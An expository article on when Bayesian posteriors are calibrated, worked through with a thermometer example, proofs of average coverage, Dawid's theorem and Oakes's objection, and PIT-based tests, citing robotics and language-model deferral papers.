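# Calibration of Bayesian posteriors: when their error guarantees hold, and how to test them with negative log-likelihood

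## Posterior beliefs, credible sets and negative log-likelihood

Bayesian inference represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and revises that distribution when data arrive. People use the revised distribution, called the posterior, to state error guarantees. For example, if a posterior puts 95% of its probability within two metres of an estimate, it supports the statement "the error is below two metres with probability 95%". A posterior is calibrated if such stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true. One common tool for examining calibration is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), a score that rises as a belief gives less probability to the true value.

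In *Distill-Belief*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) simulate a drone or ground robot searching for a gas leak. The robot takes one noisy reading at a time and maintains a probability distribution over the position and strength of the source, the wind and a few other physical quantities. It stops once the Spread, the square root of the summed variances of the source's two map coordinates, is small enough, and reports the mean position as the location. Shi and colleagues prove that if the distribution is normal, the source lies within √(−2 ln 0.05) = 2.45 times the Spread of the reported location with probability at least 95%. At a Spread of one metre, the robot can then report that its error is below 2.45 metres with at least that probability.

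The proof takes the robot's distribution as its starting point, so it cannot establish what must be true of the world for that report to be right 95% of the time. Shi and colleagues note that their guarantees are "posterior-conditional", meaning that "they certify error under the inferred belief". If the gas drifts in a way that the robot's plume formula does not allow for, the robot may still arrive at a Spread of one metre and a radius of 2.45 metres when the source is ten metres away.

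Web browsers issue reports of the same form. Under W3C's *Geolocation API* (2022), a web standard, a browser returns a position and an "accuracy" in metres, which should correspond to a 95% confidence level, though the word "should" allows exceptions. Giridhar Mandyam of Qualcomm pointed out on the standard's mailing list in 2015 that Android seemed to require only 68%. If position errors are normal and equally large in all directions, a 68% radius of 65 metres corresponds to a 95% radius of about 105 metres, so a radius is of little use to anyone who does not know its probability.

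### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian calculation needs two inputs, and the analyst supplies both. The *prior*, p(θ), is a probability distribution over the unknown quantity θ before the data come in. The *likelihood*, p(y | θ), gives the probability (or, for continuous data, the density) of each possible observation y if θ is the true value. As Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, note, the prior may reflect expert judgement, historical information or a deliberately vague assumption. Bayes' theorem combines the two inputs into the *posterior*:

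p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

The denominator p(y) is the numerator integrated over all values of θ. It makes the total probability equal one.

Here, a *posterior belief* is the distribution that an analyst or a system reports after seeing the data, even if it was not computed exactly from Bayes' theorem. The robot's posterior belief is an approximation from a small neural network. During training, a slow, nearly exact algorithm computes the posterior, and the network is trained to approximate it with a normal distribution. Only the network runs in the field.

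The smallest useful example has one unknown and one observation. Let θ be the amount by which a room's temperature differs from 20 degrees, and let y be a thermometer's reading of that difference. The prior is θ ~ N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The likelihood is y given θ ~ N(θ,1): the thermometer is right on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of one degree. Multiplying the two densities and dropping constants gives

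exp(−θ²/2) × exp(−(y − θ)²/2) = exp(−(θ − y/2)²) × exp(−y²/4)

The last factor does not involve θ, so it cancels with the same factor in the denominator of Bayes' theorem. The rest is proportional to a normal density in θ with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so the posterior is N(y/2, 1/2), with a standard deviation of √(1/2) ≈ 0.707.

Sosa and colleagues derive the general case, in which the prior is N(μ, τ²) and n readings have average ȳ. The posterior mean is (μ/τ² + nȳ) / (1/τ² + n) and the posterior variance is 1 / (1/τ² + n). The posterior mean is an average of the prior's centre and ȳ, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. With a single reading and equal variances, the weights are equal, so the estimate is halfway between 0 and y.

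The reading y affects the centre of this posterior but not its width. A reading of 3 is rather surprising under the model, which implies that only about 3% of readings fall at least that far from zero. Yet the posterior is exactly as narrow after a reading of 3 as after a reading of 0.

### Credible sets and the error radius

A *credible set* is a set of values to which the posterior belief gives a stated probability, such as 95%. Many sets meet this definition, and *CP4SBI* (2025), a paper on correcting credible sets, describes a general way to construct one. Each value of θ gets a score for how poorly it fits the posterior, and the set consists of the values whose score is below a threshold, chosen so that the set has a posterior probability of 95%. Scoring by low posterior density produces the *highest-density* set, while scoring by distance from the posterior mean produces a symmetric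 interval, which is the same set when the posterior is normal.

Suppose the thermometer reads y = 3. The posterior is then N(1.5, 0.5), with standard deviation √0.5 ≈ 0.707. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, and 1.96 × 0.707 = 1.386, so the symmetric 95% credible set runs from 0.11 to 2.89. The set of all values above 0.34 also has 95% posterior probability, but only the symmetric set bounds the distance from the estimate. The analyst reports that θ is about 1.5 and that the error is below 1.386 with probability 95%.

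The *error radius*, here 1.386, is the distance from the estimate within which the truth lies with the stated probability, according to the belief. The same definition applies in any number of dimensions. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026), a paper on investment under uncertainty, bases its "credible radius" on the same quantity, the posterior (1 − δ)-quantile of the distance between the unknown θ and its estimate, where δ is the tolerated probability of a larger error.

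Sometimes only an upper bound on the radius is available, and the bound depends on how much one assumes about the shape of the belief. If the robot's belief has a Spread of one metre and is normal and equally wide in both directions, the exact 95% radius is 1.73 metres. The 2.45 metres from the proof is enough for any normal belief with that Spread, however elongated. Shi and colleagues also give a bound that does not require normality. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an error of at least ε is at most Spread²/ε², which gives a 95% radius of 4.47 metres. They call this bound distribution-free, and it does hold for any shape of belief. However, the 5% is still a probability computed from the belief, so it may be wrong if the belief is centred in the wrong place, even with the larger radius.

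### Coverage

The *true error* is the distance between the estimate and the true value. In any one case, the credible set either contains the true value or misses it. *Coverage* is the fraction of many cases in which the credible set contains the true value, and it depends on which cases one counts.

*Average coverage* lets both the truth and the data vary as they really do. For the thermometer, one would visit many rooms, take one reading in each, form the interval y/2 ± 1.386, measure the actual temperature by a better method, and record the proportion of intervals that contained it. *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026) does the equivalent for a posterior that a computer has learned, using a test set of 4,096 pairs of true parameter and data. For each pair, it constructs the highest-density set from the data and checks whether the true parameter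 lies inside, then averages the results over all pairs. With that many pairs, chance moves a proportion near 95% by only about 0.7 percentage points either way.

*Fixed-truth coverage* is the fraction of intervals that contain the true value when that value stays fixed and only the data vary. To estimate it for a room where θ is 2, one would take thousands of independent readings there, compute an interval from each, and find the fraction that contain 2. This is what "coverage" means in frequentist statistics, which treats the unknown as a fixed number and assigns probabilities only to repeatable events. *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015) defines coverage as the probability, under the true distribution of the data, that the credible region contains the target. It distinguishes this from the region's *credibility level*, the probability the posterior gives to the region.

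### Negative log-likelihood and entropy

Coverage records a hit or a miss and nothing else. With y = 3, a true value of 0.1 falls just outside the interval and a true value of −5 falls far outside, yet each counts as one miss. A *scoring rule* uses more of the belief. It assigns a number to a probabilistic forecast on the basis of the forecast and of what actually happened, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, put it. NLL is the logarithmic scoring rule with the sign arranged so that lower is better:

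NLL = −log q(θ*)

Here q is the stated belief, θ* is the true value and the logarithm is natural, so the score is in *nats*. A forecaster who gave 80% to the outcome that occurred scores 0.22 nats, and one who gave it 20% scores 1.61. Strimmer Lab's *Evaluation*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the score depends only on the probability or density at the observed outcome, not on how the belief distributes the rest.

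For a normal belief with mean m and variance v, taking minus the logarithm of the density gives

NLL = ½ log(2πv) + (θ* − m)² / (2v)

The first term falls as the belief narrows. The second is the squared error divided by twice the variance, so the same error adds more to the negative log-likelihood when the belief is narrower. In the thermometer example v = 1/2, and the formula reduces to 0.572 + (θ* − m)².

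After a reading of 3, the estimate is m = 1.5. If the true value is 1.0, the error is 0.5 and the NLL is 0.572 + 0.25 = 0.822 nats. If the true value is −0.5, the error is 2, which is beyond the radius of 1.386, and the NLL is 0.572 + 4 = 4.572 nats. The difference of 3.75 nats means that the belief's density is about 43 times as high at the first value as at the second, since e^3.75 ≈ 43.

Suppose a second analyst states the same mean with half the standard deviation (a variance of 1/8). The near miss now scores 0.879 nats, slightly more than before, and the bad miss scores 15.88. Had the true value been exactly 1.5, the second analyst would have scored −0.12 and the first 0.572. The NLL of a continuous quantity can be negative because a density can exceed one. It also depends on the unit of measurement. Restating a position in centimetres instead of metres adds log 100 = 4.61 nats per coordinate,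 even though the belief is the same.

An NLL of 0.8 or 4.6 therefore needs something to stand against, and *entropy* provides it. The entropy of a belief is the average NLL that would result if the true values came from the belief itself. In that case the average squared error equals v, the second term of the formula averages ½, and the entropy of a normal belief is

½ log(2πv) + ½ = ½ log(2πev)

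With v = 1/2, the entropy is 1.072 nats, which an analyst can compute without knowing the true value. The near miss scored 0.25 nats below this figure and the bad miss 3.5 nats above it. One bad miss is weak evidence against a belief, since the posterior assigns a probability of about 0.5% to an error of 2 or more. Comparing average NLL with average entropy over many cases tests calibration, but the test has blind spots that need separate treatment.

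### The probability in the belief and the frequency in the world

The sentence "the error is below 1.386 with probability 95%" can be read in two ways. Sosa and colleagues trace the split to the meaning of probability itself: on the subjective interpretation a probability is a personal evaluation of an uncertain event, and on the frequentist one it is a long-run relative frequency. Write Q for probabilities computed from the stated belief and P for frequencies in the process that actually produces truths and readings. The two readings are then

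Q(|θ − 1.5| ≤ 1.386 given y = 3)

P(|θ − 1.5| ≤ 1.386 given y = 3)

The first is an area under the curve of N(1.5, 0.5). It equals 0.95, which anyone can check with a table of the normal distribution, without taking any measurements. A bound of this kind is called a *posterior-conditional guarantee*. Finding the second would require collecting the rooms where the thermometer read 3, measuring their temperatures accurately, and counting how many fall in the credible set.

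Published results contain both kinds of number, sometimes side by side. Shi and colleagues report a 96% success rate for their robot in simulated gas fields. An episode succeeds when the Spread falls below the chosen tolerance before time runs out, so the 96% measures how often the belief became narrow enough. They separately measure the distance between the reported location and the true one, which they can do because the simulator provides the true location. A robot at a real leak could compute its Spread but not this distance.

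The two kinds of guarantee can differ greatly. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* compares its credible radius with one that would contain the true distribution of returns at a set frequency, whatever that distribution was. Halving the credible radius takes four times as much data, while halving the other takes about 34 million times as much in the paper's 25-dimensional setting. The paper therefore offers the credible radius as a way to choose a safety margin without setting data aside for tuning, and disclaims coverage. Much of the difference arises because the second radius has to hold for any true distribution, whereas the credible radius, like the 1.386, is calculated by taking the prior and the likelihood as given.

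## Why the guarantee holds when the model is right

For a given thermometer reading, the probability Q computed from the belief and the frequency P among real rooms can differ. They agree if the prior matches how room temperatures vary, the likelihood matches how the thermometer errs, and the analyst computes the posterior correctly. The proof shows where each condition is used.

### The theorem and its proof

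The theorem has four premises:

- Right prior: the true values θ come from the assumed prior p(θ).
- Right likelihood: given θ, the data y come from the assumed likelihood p(y | θ).
- Exact computation: the stated belief is the posterior that Bayes' theorem gives for that prior and likelihood.
- A set fixed by the data: y alone determines the credible set C(y), and the belief gives it probability 95%.

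Under these premises, for any data y, C(y) contains the truth in 95% of the cases that share y. Its average coverage over all y is therefore also 95%.

To prove this, start with the pairs (θ, y) that the world produces. If the prior and the likelihood are right, these pairs have joint density p(θ) p(y | θ). Dividing by the integral over θ gives the distribution of truths among the cases with one particular y:

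p(θ) p(y | θ) / p(y)

This is the right-hand side of Bayes' theorem, so if the computation is exact, it equals the stated belief. P and Q are then the same distribution over θ given y.

Next, take the credible set. Because y alone determines C(y), it is one fixed set for all the cases with that y, and P and Q give it the same probability:

P(θ ∈ C(y) given y) = Q(θ ∈ C(y) given y) = 0.95

Finally, average over the data:

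P(θ ∈ C(y)) = ∫ P(θ ∈ C(y) given y) p(y) dy = ∫ 0.95 p(y) dy = 0.95

This last step uses the law of iterated expectation, which states that the average of the conditional averages equals the overall average. The weights p(y) do not affect the result because the conditional average is 0.95 for every y.

*Bayesian Posteriors are Calibrated by Definition*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, presents the argument as a simulation in which θ is drawn from the prior and then y from the likelihood. The pair has the same distribution as if y were drawn first from p(y) and θ then from the posterior. The true value is therefore a random draw from the posterior, and it lands in a 50% interval exactly 50% of the time. The post cautions that analysts "almost never believe" they have the true process that generates their data.

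The thermometer allows a direct check. Write the reading as y = θ + ε, where ε is the thermometer's error. The distance from the estimate to the truth is then

θ − y/2 = (θ − ε)/2

The estimate's error has variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2 and standard deviation 0.707, so it lies within 1.386 of zero 95% of the time. In the numerator, one 1 is the variance of real room temperatures and the other is the variance of the thermometer's real errors. If either variance differs from what the analyst assumed, the 95% figure no longer follows.

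### Probability given the data, average coverage and fixed-truth coverage

The theorem establishes the probability given the data and the average coverage. It says nothing about fixed-truth coverage.

For the thermometer, fixed-truth coverage is easy to calculate. The interval y/2 ± 1.386 contains θ when y is within 2.772 of 2θ. Readings in a room with true value θ follow N(θ,1), so

coverage at θ = Φ(θ + 2.772) − Φ(θ − 2.772)

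where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This gives 99.4% at θ = 0, 96% at θ = 1, 78% at θ = 2 and 41% at θ = 3. Coverage falls because the posterior mean is halfway between the reading and zero. In a room where θ is 3, the estimate is 1.5 on average, which is already further from the truth than the error radius.

Rooms far from 20 degrees are rare if the prior is right. About 74% are within 1.13 degrees of 20, where coverage exceeds 95%, and only 0.3% are more than three degrees away. Weighted by how often each temperature occurs, coverage averages exactly 95%.

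Among all rooms that read 3, the interval from 0.11 to 2.89 contains the true value 95% of the time, because most of those rooms are nearer 1.5 and the thermometer happened to read high. Intervals for rooms whose true value is 3 contain that value 41% of the time. The analyst knows the reading but not the true value, so 95% is the relevant figure for someone who trusts the prior.

An analyst who does not trust the prior can use y ± 1.96, the standard 95% confidence interval of frequentist statistics. In every room, this interval contains the true temperature for 95% of readings, because the thermometer's error exceeds 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time. However, the posterior probability that the interval contains the true temperature varies with the reading. After a reading of 3, the interval runs from 1.04 to 4.96, and its probability under the posterior N(1.5, 0.5) is only 74%.

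| Interval | Probability given the data | Average coverage | Fixed-truth coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| y/2 ± 1.386 | 95% for every y | 95% | 99.4% at θ = 0, 78% at θ = 2, 41% at θ = 3 |
| y ± 1.96 | 99.4% at y = 0, 74% at y = 3 | 95% | 95% for every θ |

Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, prove the general relation between the last two columns. If a procedure covers every fixed truth at least 95% of the time, its average coverage is at least 95% under any prior, because an average of numbers that are all at least 0.95 is at least 0.95. This requires the right likelihood but not the right prior. In the thermometer example, getting this protection means using an interval wider by a factor of √2.

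Liu and colleagues also state the Bayesian guarantee for all probability levels at once. They give each value of θ a *possibility*, the largest α at which the credible set of probability 1 − α contains that value. The estimate has possibility 1. After a reading of 3, the ends of the 95% interval have possibility 0.05. The value −0.5, two degrees from the estimate, has a possibility of about 0.005.

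*Strong Bayesian validity* means that, for each α, the true value has possibility α or less in at most a fraction α of cases. *Weak Bayesian validity* is about hypotheses, such as "this room is no warmer than 20 degrees". The possibility of a hypothesis is the highest possibility of any value it includes. After a reading of 3, this hypothesis has possibility 0.034, twice its posterior probability of 0.017. Weak validity means that, for each α, a hypothesis is true but has possibility α or less in at most a fraction α of cases, even if the analyst chooses the hypothesis after seeing the data.

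The strong form follows from the iterated-expectation proof, applied to the event that the true value has possibility α or less. The weak form follows from the strong one because a true value inside a hypothesis cannot have a higher possibility than the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues stress that both forms depend on the right prior and that a wrong one can invalidate either.

### Choosing when to stop and what to report

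In frequentist statistics, the rule for when to stop collecting data can change an interval's coverage, even if the final data are the same. Under the theorem's premises, average coverage does not depend on the stopping rule.

Suppose the analyst takes readings one at a time and decides after each whether to continue. Whether she stops after n readings depends only on those readings, so her stopping adds no information about θ. Her posterior is therefore the same as if she had planned n readings from the start. Under that posterior, her credible set has a 95% probability of containing θ. This holds at every possible stopping point, so the average over them is also 95%.

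A stopping rule can reduce coverage at a fixed temperature to zero without changing average coverage over the prior. Suppose the analyst keeps taking readings until her 95% interval excludes zero, so that she can report that the room is not at 20 degrees. After n readings with sum S, the posterior is N(S/(n+1), 1/(n+1)), and the interval excludes zero once |S| exceeds 1.96√(n+1). If the room is at exactly 20 degrees, S is a sum of pure errors, and the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far such sums stray from zero, implies that |S| is certain to exceed this threshold eventually. The analyst therefore always ends with an interval that misses the truth, so coverage at θ = 0 is zero. Average coverage is still exactly 95%, because the prior gives no probability to a room at exactly 20 degrees, and higher coverage elsewhere offsets the low coverage in rooms very close to 20.

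By the same reasoning, an analyst can select which results to publish. If she reports only rooms with readings above 2.5, 95% of the reported intervals still contain the truth, because the 95% rate holds at each reading separately.

Selection breaks the coverage guarantee when it depends on information about θ that the posterior leaves out. Suppose the analyst visits only rooms whose occupants complain of the heat, and they complain whenever the room is more than two degrees above 20. Coverage in those rooms is about 65%, because the complaint is evidence about θ that the posterior N(y/2, 1/2) does not include. If the analyst included the complaint in the data, with a likelihood for complaints, she would get a different posterior, and its credible sets would have their stated coverage.

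The gas-seeking robot of Shi and colleagues uses its readings to decide where to measure next and when to stop. Neither choice would invalidate its error radius if its model and computation were right.

### Acting only when the stated chance of error is low

A system can also use its belief to decide which cases to answer and which to refer to a person. Let e(y) be the probability, according to the belief, that the system's answer is wrong given data y. The system answers if e(y) ≤ α and otherwise defers. If the belief is calibrated, a fraction e(y) of the answers given on data y are wrong. The error rate among the answered cases is an average of these fractions, each at most α, so it is also at most α.

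Suppose an analyst uses the thermometer to decide whether a room is warmer or colder than 20 degrees. If the reading differs from 20 by y degrees, the more probable answer is "warmer" when y is positive and "colder" when it is negative. The posterior probability that this answer is wrong is Φ(−|y|/√2). With α = 5%, she answers only when the reading is at least 2.33 degrees from 20, which happens in 10% of rooms. Across those rooms, the posterior error probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 5%, so 2.5% of her answers are wrong, half the permitted rate.

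*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson et al., 2026) applies this threshold to text from a language model. The method divides an answer into separate claims, and another language model rates the probability that each claim is true given that the earlier ones are true. The product of the ratings estimates the probability that the whole answer is true, and only answers whose product is at least 1 − α remain eligible. If every one of these conditional ratings were calibrated, the chance that an eligible answer contains a false claim would be at most α.

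Emmenegger and colleagues describe that assumption as unrealistic and set the threshold from data instead. They take a sample of prompts, check which of the model's answers are true, and choose the lowest threshold at which a cautious estimate of the error rate is at most α. The ratings then don't need to be calibrated, but new prompts must be *exchangeable* with the sample, meaning that the order of the prompts doesn't affect their joint probability. Because abstentions count as correct, a 5% bound on all responses allows up to 10% of the actual answers to contain a false claim if the system abstains half the time.

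*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the stated probability with one estimated from past cases. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system summarises the debate with two numbers: the average probability the models give to the leading answer, and its margin over the runner-up. It then finds past debates with similar summaries and computes the proportion in which the leading answer was correct. From this it subtracts one allowance for differences between the debates and another for chance. If the result is at least 1 − α, the system acts on the answer. If no round reaches that threshold, it passes the question to a person.

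Wang and colleagues list four assumptions:

- The past questions are exchangeable with the new one and independent of it.
- The summary and the leading answer depend only on the debate so far.
- The allowance for imperfect similarity is large enough.
- In the cases where the system might act, the two-number summary overstates the chance of a correct answer by at most a fixed amount ε, compared with what the full debate would imply.

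We need the last assumption because the decision to stop depends on the whole course of the debate, while the estimate describes all debates that share the current summary. It serves the same purpose as requiring the thermometer analyst to select only on information she used to form her belief.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the system acts and is wrong is at most δ + α + ε, where δ is the chance that the estimate from past cases is too high. The bound on the error rate among cases where the system acts is looser, because δ is divided by the fraction of cases in which it acts. In the experiments, δ was 3%, which adds about 4 percentage points to this bound if the system acts on 77% of the questions, but 30 points if it acts on 10%. If one of the last two assumptions fails with some probability, the bound increases by that probability.

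Wang and colleagues report that, on the benchmarks where the rule led to action, wrong actions used 9–12% of the permitted budget and up to 96% of the acted-on answers were correct. Wrong actions used little of the budget partly because they chose each budget on training data, picking the one that allowed the most automation while wrong actions used no more than 10% of it.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

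Average coverage describes many separate cases, each with a new truth and new data. A weather forecaster, by contrast, has one sequence of days, and each day's weather may depend on all the earlier ones. Dawid proves a similar guarantee for this setting in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). According to *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), his interest in when probability forecasts mean anything began at regular meetings where doctors and statisticians discussed clinical decisions.

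Dawid's forecaster is *coherent*, meaning roughly that no combination of bets he considers fair is certain to lose him money. His probabilities then obey the usual laws, and he can be treated as having one joint distribution, Π, over everything that might happen on all future days. Each day he forecasts the probability of rain tomorrow by conditioning Π on everything he has learned so far, including how his earlier forecasts turned out.

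To test him, someone selects a set of days and compares the proportion on which it rained with the average forecast for those days. The tester may use any selection rule, as long as they decide whether to include each day before seeing its weather. By the theorem, the difference between the proportion of rainy days and the average forecast tends to zero, with probability one according to Π, if the selected set keeps growing. For example, if the tester selects the days with a forecast close to 30%, rain falls on close to 30% of them in the long run.

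The proof uses the discrepancy on each selected day, which is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. Given the past, the expected discrepancy is zero, because the forecast is by definition the expected value of the outcome under Π. Its variance is at most 1/4, because the outcome is either 0 or 1. Dawid divides the discrepancy on the nth selected day by n and adds up the results. The variances of these terms sum to at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/4 ≈ 0.41. A running sum whose terms have expectation zero given the past is a *martingale*, and a martingale with bounded variance converges with probability one. Kronecker's lemma, a standard result about series, then implies that the average of the discrepancies tends to zero.

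The proof does not assume that different days are independent. It also applies to credible sets, with "the temperature fell inside the interval" in place of "it rained". If a forecaster states a 75% interval every day, then under Π the hits and misses are distributed like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, however strongly the temperatures depend on one another.

The proof does need *feedback*, meaning that the forecaster must learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose an analyst takes one reading in one room and reports the same 95% interval a thousand times without learning whether it is right. The reports are then either all right or all wrong. Across many such rooms, an average of 95% of reports are still right, but no single run has that proportion. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) likewise concludes that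 a coherent forecaster who knows all previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated, but that without feedback this requires a further condition.

An uncomfortable consequence of the theorem is that a coherent forecaster cannot depart from Π to correct for past errors. Suppose he states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and the actual maximum exceeds it on 80 of the first 100 days. Under Π, the chance of 80 or more is about 6 in 10 billion. He has already used everything he knows, including those 80 days, to choose tomorrow's median, so Π still gives a probability of one half to a higher temperature. A sensible person would conclude that the medians are too low and raise the next one, but a forecaster who did this would no longer be coherent.

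### Oakes's objection

Dawid suggested that the conflict would disappear if some coherent distribution could never be miscalibrated, though he doubted that one existed. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none does. For any coherent distribution Π, Oakes describes weather for which Π's forecasts are miscalibrated. Each day's true chance of rain is a function of that day's forecast, chosen so that the two are never equal. For example, if rain has an 80% chance whenever the forecast is 30%, it rains on about 80% of the days with a 30% forecast.

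*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) gives a simpler version in which it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. No forecasting rule, Bayesian or not, is calibrated on the sequence built against it this way. Someone else who knew the rule could predict the sequence perfectly.

Dawid accepted the result. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits his comment on Oakes's note with a different proof. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) cites the same comment for tracing the simple adversary argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. Oakes's result is compatible with the calibration theorem. Oakes shows that the set of sequences on which Π's forecasts fail is never empty, and by the theorem, Π gives this set probability zero.

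Vovk and Shafer prove that a forecaster can pass any given set of statistical tests, however the outcomes arise, even if the adversary chooses them, provided he picks each forecast partly at random and hides it until the outcome is known. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) shows that a forecaster who does not randomise can still guarantee a weaker property, continuous calibration.

Mark Schervish strengthened the objection by showing that every forecasting rule fails on uncountably many sequences. There are even sequences on which every rule that a computer could carry out fails. According to Belot, Dawid replied that these last sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because any computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero.

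Belot disputes this using topology, which has its own notion of a negligible set. He imagines two players who take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days by as many days as they like. One of them wants to spoil the forecaster's calibration. Whatever the record so far, she can add enough days that go against the forecasts to leave the average discrepancy above 0.25 on the days with low forecasts or below −0.25 on the days with high ones. She can do this on every turn, so the forecaster does not become calibrated in the long run. The sequences on which any given forecasting rule is calibrated are therefore topologically negligible.

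Belot's result is weak evidence about how forecasters will do in practice, because topological size does not measure how often a sequence occurs. For someone who says "one half" before every toss of a fair coin, the result implies that the sequences in which half the tosses are heads in the long run are topologically negligible too, yet everyone expects a fair coin to produce one of them. The result does show, however, that "almost" in "almost every sequence" depends on Π, which is what is in doubt.

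### What a forecaster's certainty is worth

Under Dawid's theorem, any coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated. Coherence is a weak requirement, so this certainty is no evidence of skill. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, so he is as certain of being calibrated as the best meteorologist.

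Forecasters who disagree can each assign probability one to being calibrated, but they cannot all be right. Dawid (1985) proves in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that any two sequences of forecasts for the same outcomes must agree in the long run if both meet his criterion of calibration, which covers a wide range of selected subsequences as well as the whole sequence. If one forecaster says 30% every day and another says 60%, at least one of them is miscalibrated.

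Calibration against real outcomes requires an assumption about the world. Dawid gives one for forecasts based on a statistical model with an unknown parameter. If the model includes the true process, enough data would reveal the parameter, and the prior rules out none of its values, then under weak regularity conditions the forecasts approach the true probabilities and become calibrated. Unlike the thermometer's credible sets, these forecasts do not need the true values to come from the prior, because the data eventually outweigh it. But the model must still include the true process. For example, a forecaster who treats days as independent and has seen r rainy days out of n might forecast rain with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2). If each day actually has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, this forecast settles near 50%, which matches the overall frequency of rain. A tester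 who looks only at days after a rainy day will find the error, because it rains on 80% of them.

Certainty does provide a way to refute the belief. If a forecaster names an outcome in advance and gives it a probability of almost zero, its occurrence counts heavily against him. Dawid therefore advises a forecaster to treat his own distribution as tentatively as he would a computer program for medical diagnosis, and to revise or replace it when its predictions fail. He admits that such a revision is incoherent and is not guaranteed to give better results. Kadane objects that no finite run of days can contradict a claim about the infinite long run, and asks what finite evidence should persuade a forecaster that he is miscalibrated. Dawid offers no exact rule, only the general practice of a significance test, in which the forecaster chooses the event beforehand and doubts the distribution if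 it occurs.

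## What it can mean for a posterior to be calibrated

Dawid's tester chooses the days on which to compare forecasts with the weather, and a forecaster who is right over all days may be wrong on the days after rain. The same is true of posteriors. "The error is below r with probability 95%" becomes a claim about frequencies only once someone says which cases to count, and the senses of calibration differ mainly in that choice. From weakest to strongest, a posterior can have:

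- correct average coverage at one level, such as 95%
- uniform PIT values, which give correct average coverage at every level
- calibration given the stated belief, so that the truths follow the belief within every group of cases that share it
- agreement with the correct posterior for every data set

Each sense implies the ones above it, and none implies the ones below it.

### Coverage at one level and at every level

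Correct average coverage at 95% means that the stated error radius holds in 95% of all cases, but it guarantees nothing at other levels. Suppose the thermometer analyst replaces the correct posterior N(y/2, 1/2) with a flat belief, which spreads its probability evenly over all values within 1.459 of y/2. The middle 95% of that range is still y/2 ± 1.386, so coverage is still 95%. But the flat belief's 50% interval contains the truth in 70% of rooms, and errors above 1.459 occur in 3.9% of rooms, though the flat belief gives them zero probability.

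The probability integral transform (PIT) value can be used to check all levels together. It is the probability that the belief assigns to values below the truth. After a reading of 3, the correct posterior is N(1.5, 0.5), so the PIT value is 0.24 if the true value is 1.0 and 0.976 if it is 2.9. The central 95% interval contains the truth exactly when the PIT value is between 0.025 and 0.975, which happens in 95% of cases if PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) points out that, by the same reasoning, every interval bounded by quantiles of the belief then has its stated coverage.

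Beliefs that are too narrow produce too many PIT values near 0 and 1, and beliefs that are too wide produce too many near 0.5. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (Cockayne, Graham et al., 2022) illustrates both errors with the thermometer's prior and likelihood. If the analyst keeps the correct mean, her 95% intervals contain the truth 83% of the time when she halves the variance and 99.4% of the time when she doubles it.

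Correct coverage for an error radius requires slightly more than uniform PIT values. If a belief is symmetric, the values within the radius form a central interval, and the argument above applies. If the beliefs are skewed in different directions, the same distance from the mean falls at different quantiles in different cases, and the radius can have the wrong coverage even though the PIT values are uniform.

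### Errors that cancel

Uniformity describes the PIT values of all cases together, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose an analyst measures equally many rooms in an old building and a new one, and her beliefs are too narrow in the old building and too wide in the new one. The quartiles of each belief divide it into four ranges with 25% probability each. In the old building, each outer range contains the truth in 37.5% of rooms and each inner range in 12.5%. In the new building, each outer range contains it in 12.5% of rooms and each inner range in 37.5%. Over both buildings, each range contains the truth in 25% of rooms, and if the PIT values are spread evenly within each range, they are uniform.

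Yet her 50% intervals contain the truth in 25% of the old rooms and 75% of the new ones. Her 95% intervals contain it in 92.5% of the old rooms and 97.5% of the new ones. In the old building, the truth therefore falls outside the 95% interval 7.5% of the time, one and a half times the stated 5%, and no check on the pooled PIT values would reveal this.

Biases can also cancel. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) discusses an "unfocused" forecaster. In the thermometer version, the analyst tosses a coin and states an equal mixture of the correct posterior and a copy of it shifted one degree up after heads or one degree down after tails. The heads belief then has the same shape as the tails belief but is one degree higher.

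To see that the PIT values are uniform, let G be the cumulative distribution function of the correct posterior, and let a be the point below which the heads belief puts probability u. The corresponding point of the tails belief is a − 1. The truth falls below these points with probability G(a) after heads and G(a − 1) after tails, which averages to

½G(a) + ½G(a − 1) = u

because the left-hand side is also the probability that the heads belief gives to values below a. So a fraction u of PIT values fall below u, for every u. But the truth is below the stated median in 76% of rooms after heads and in 24% after tails.

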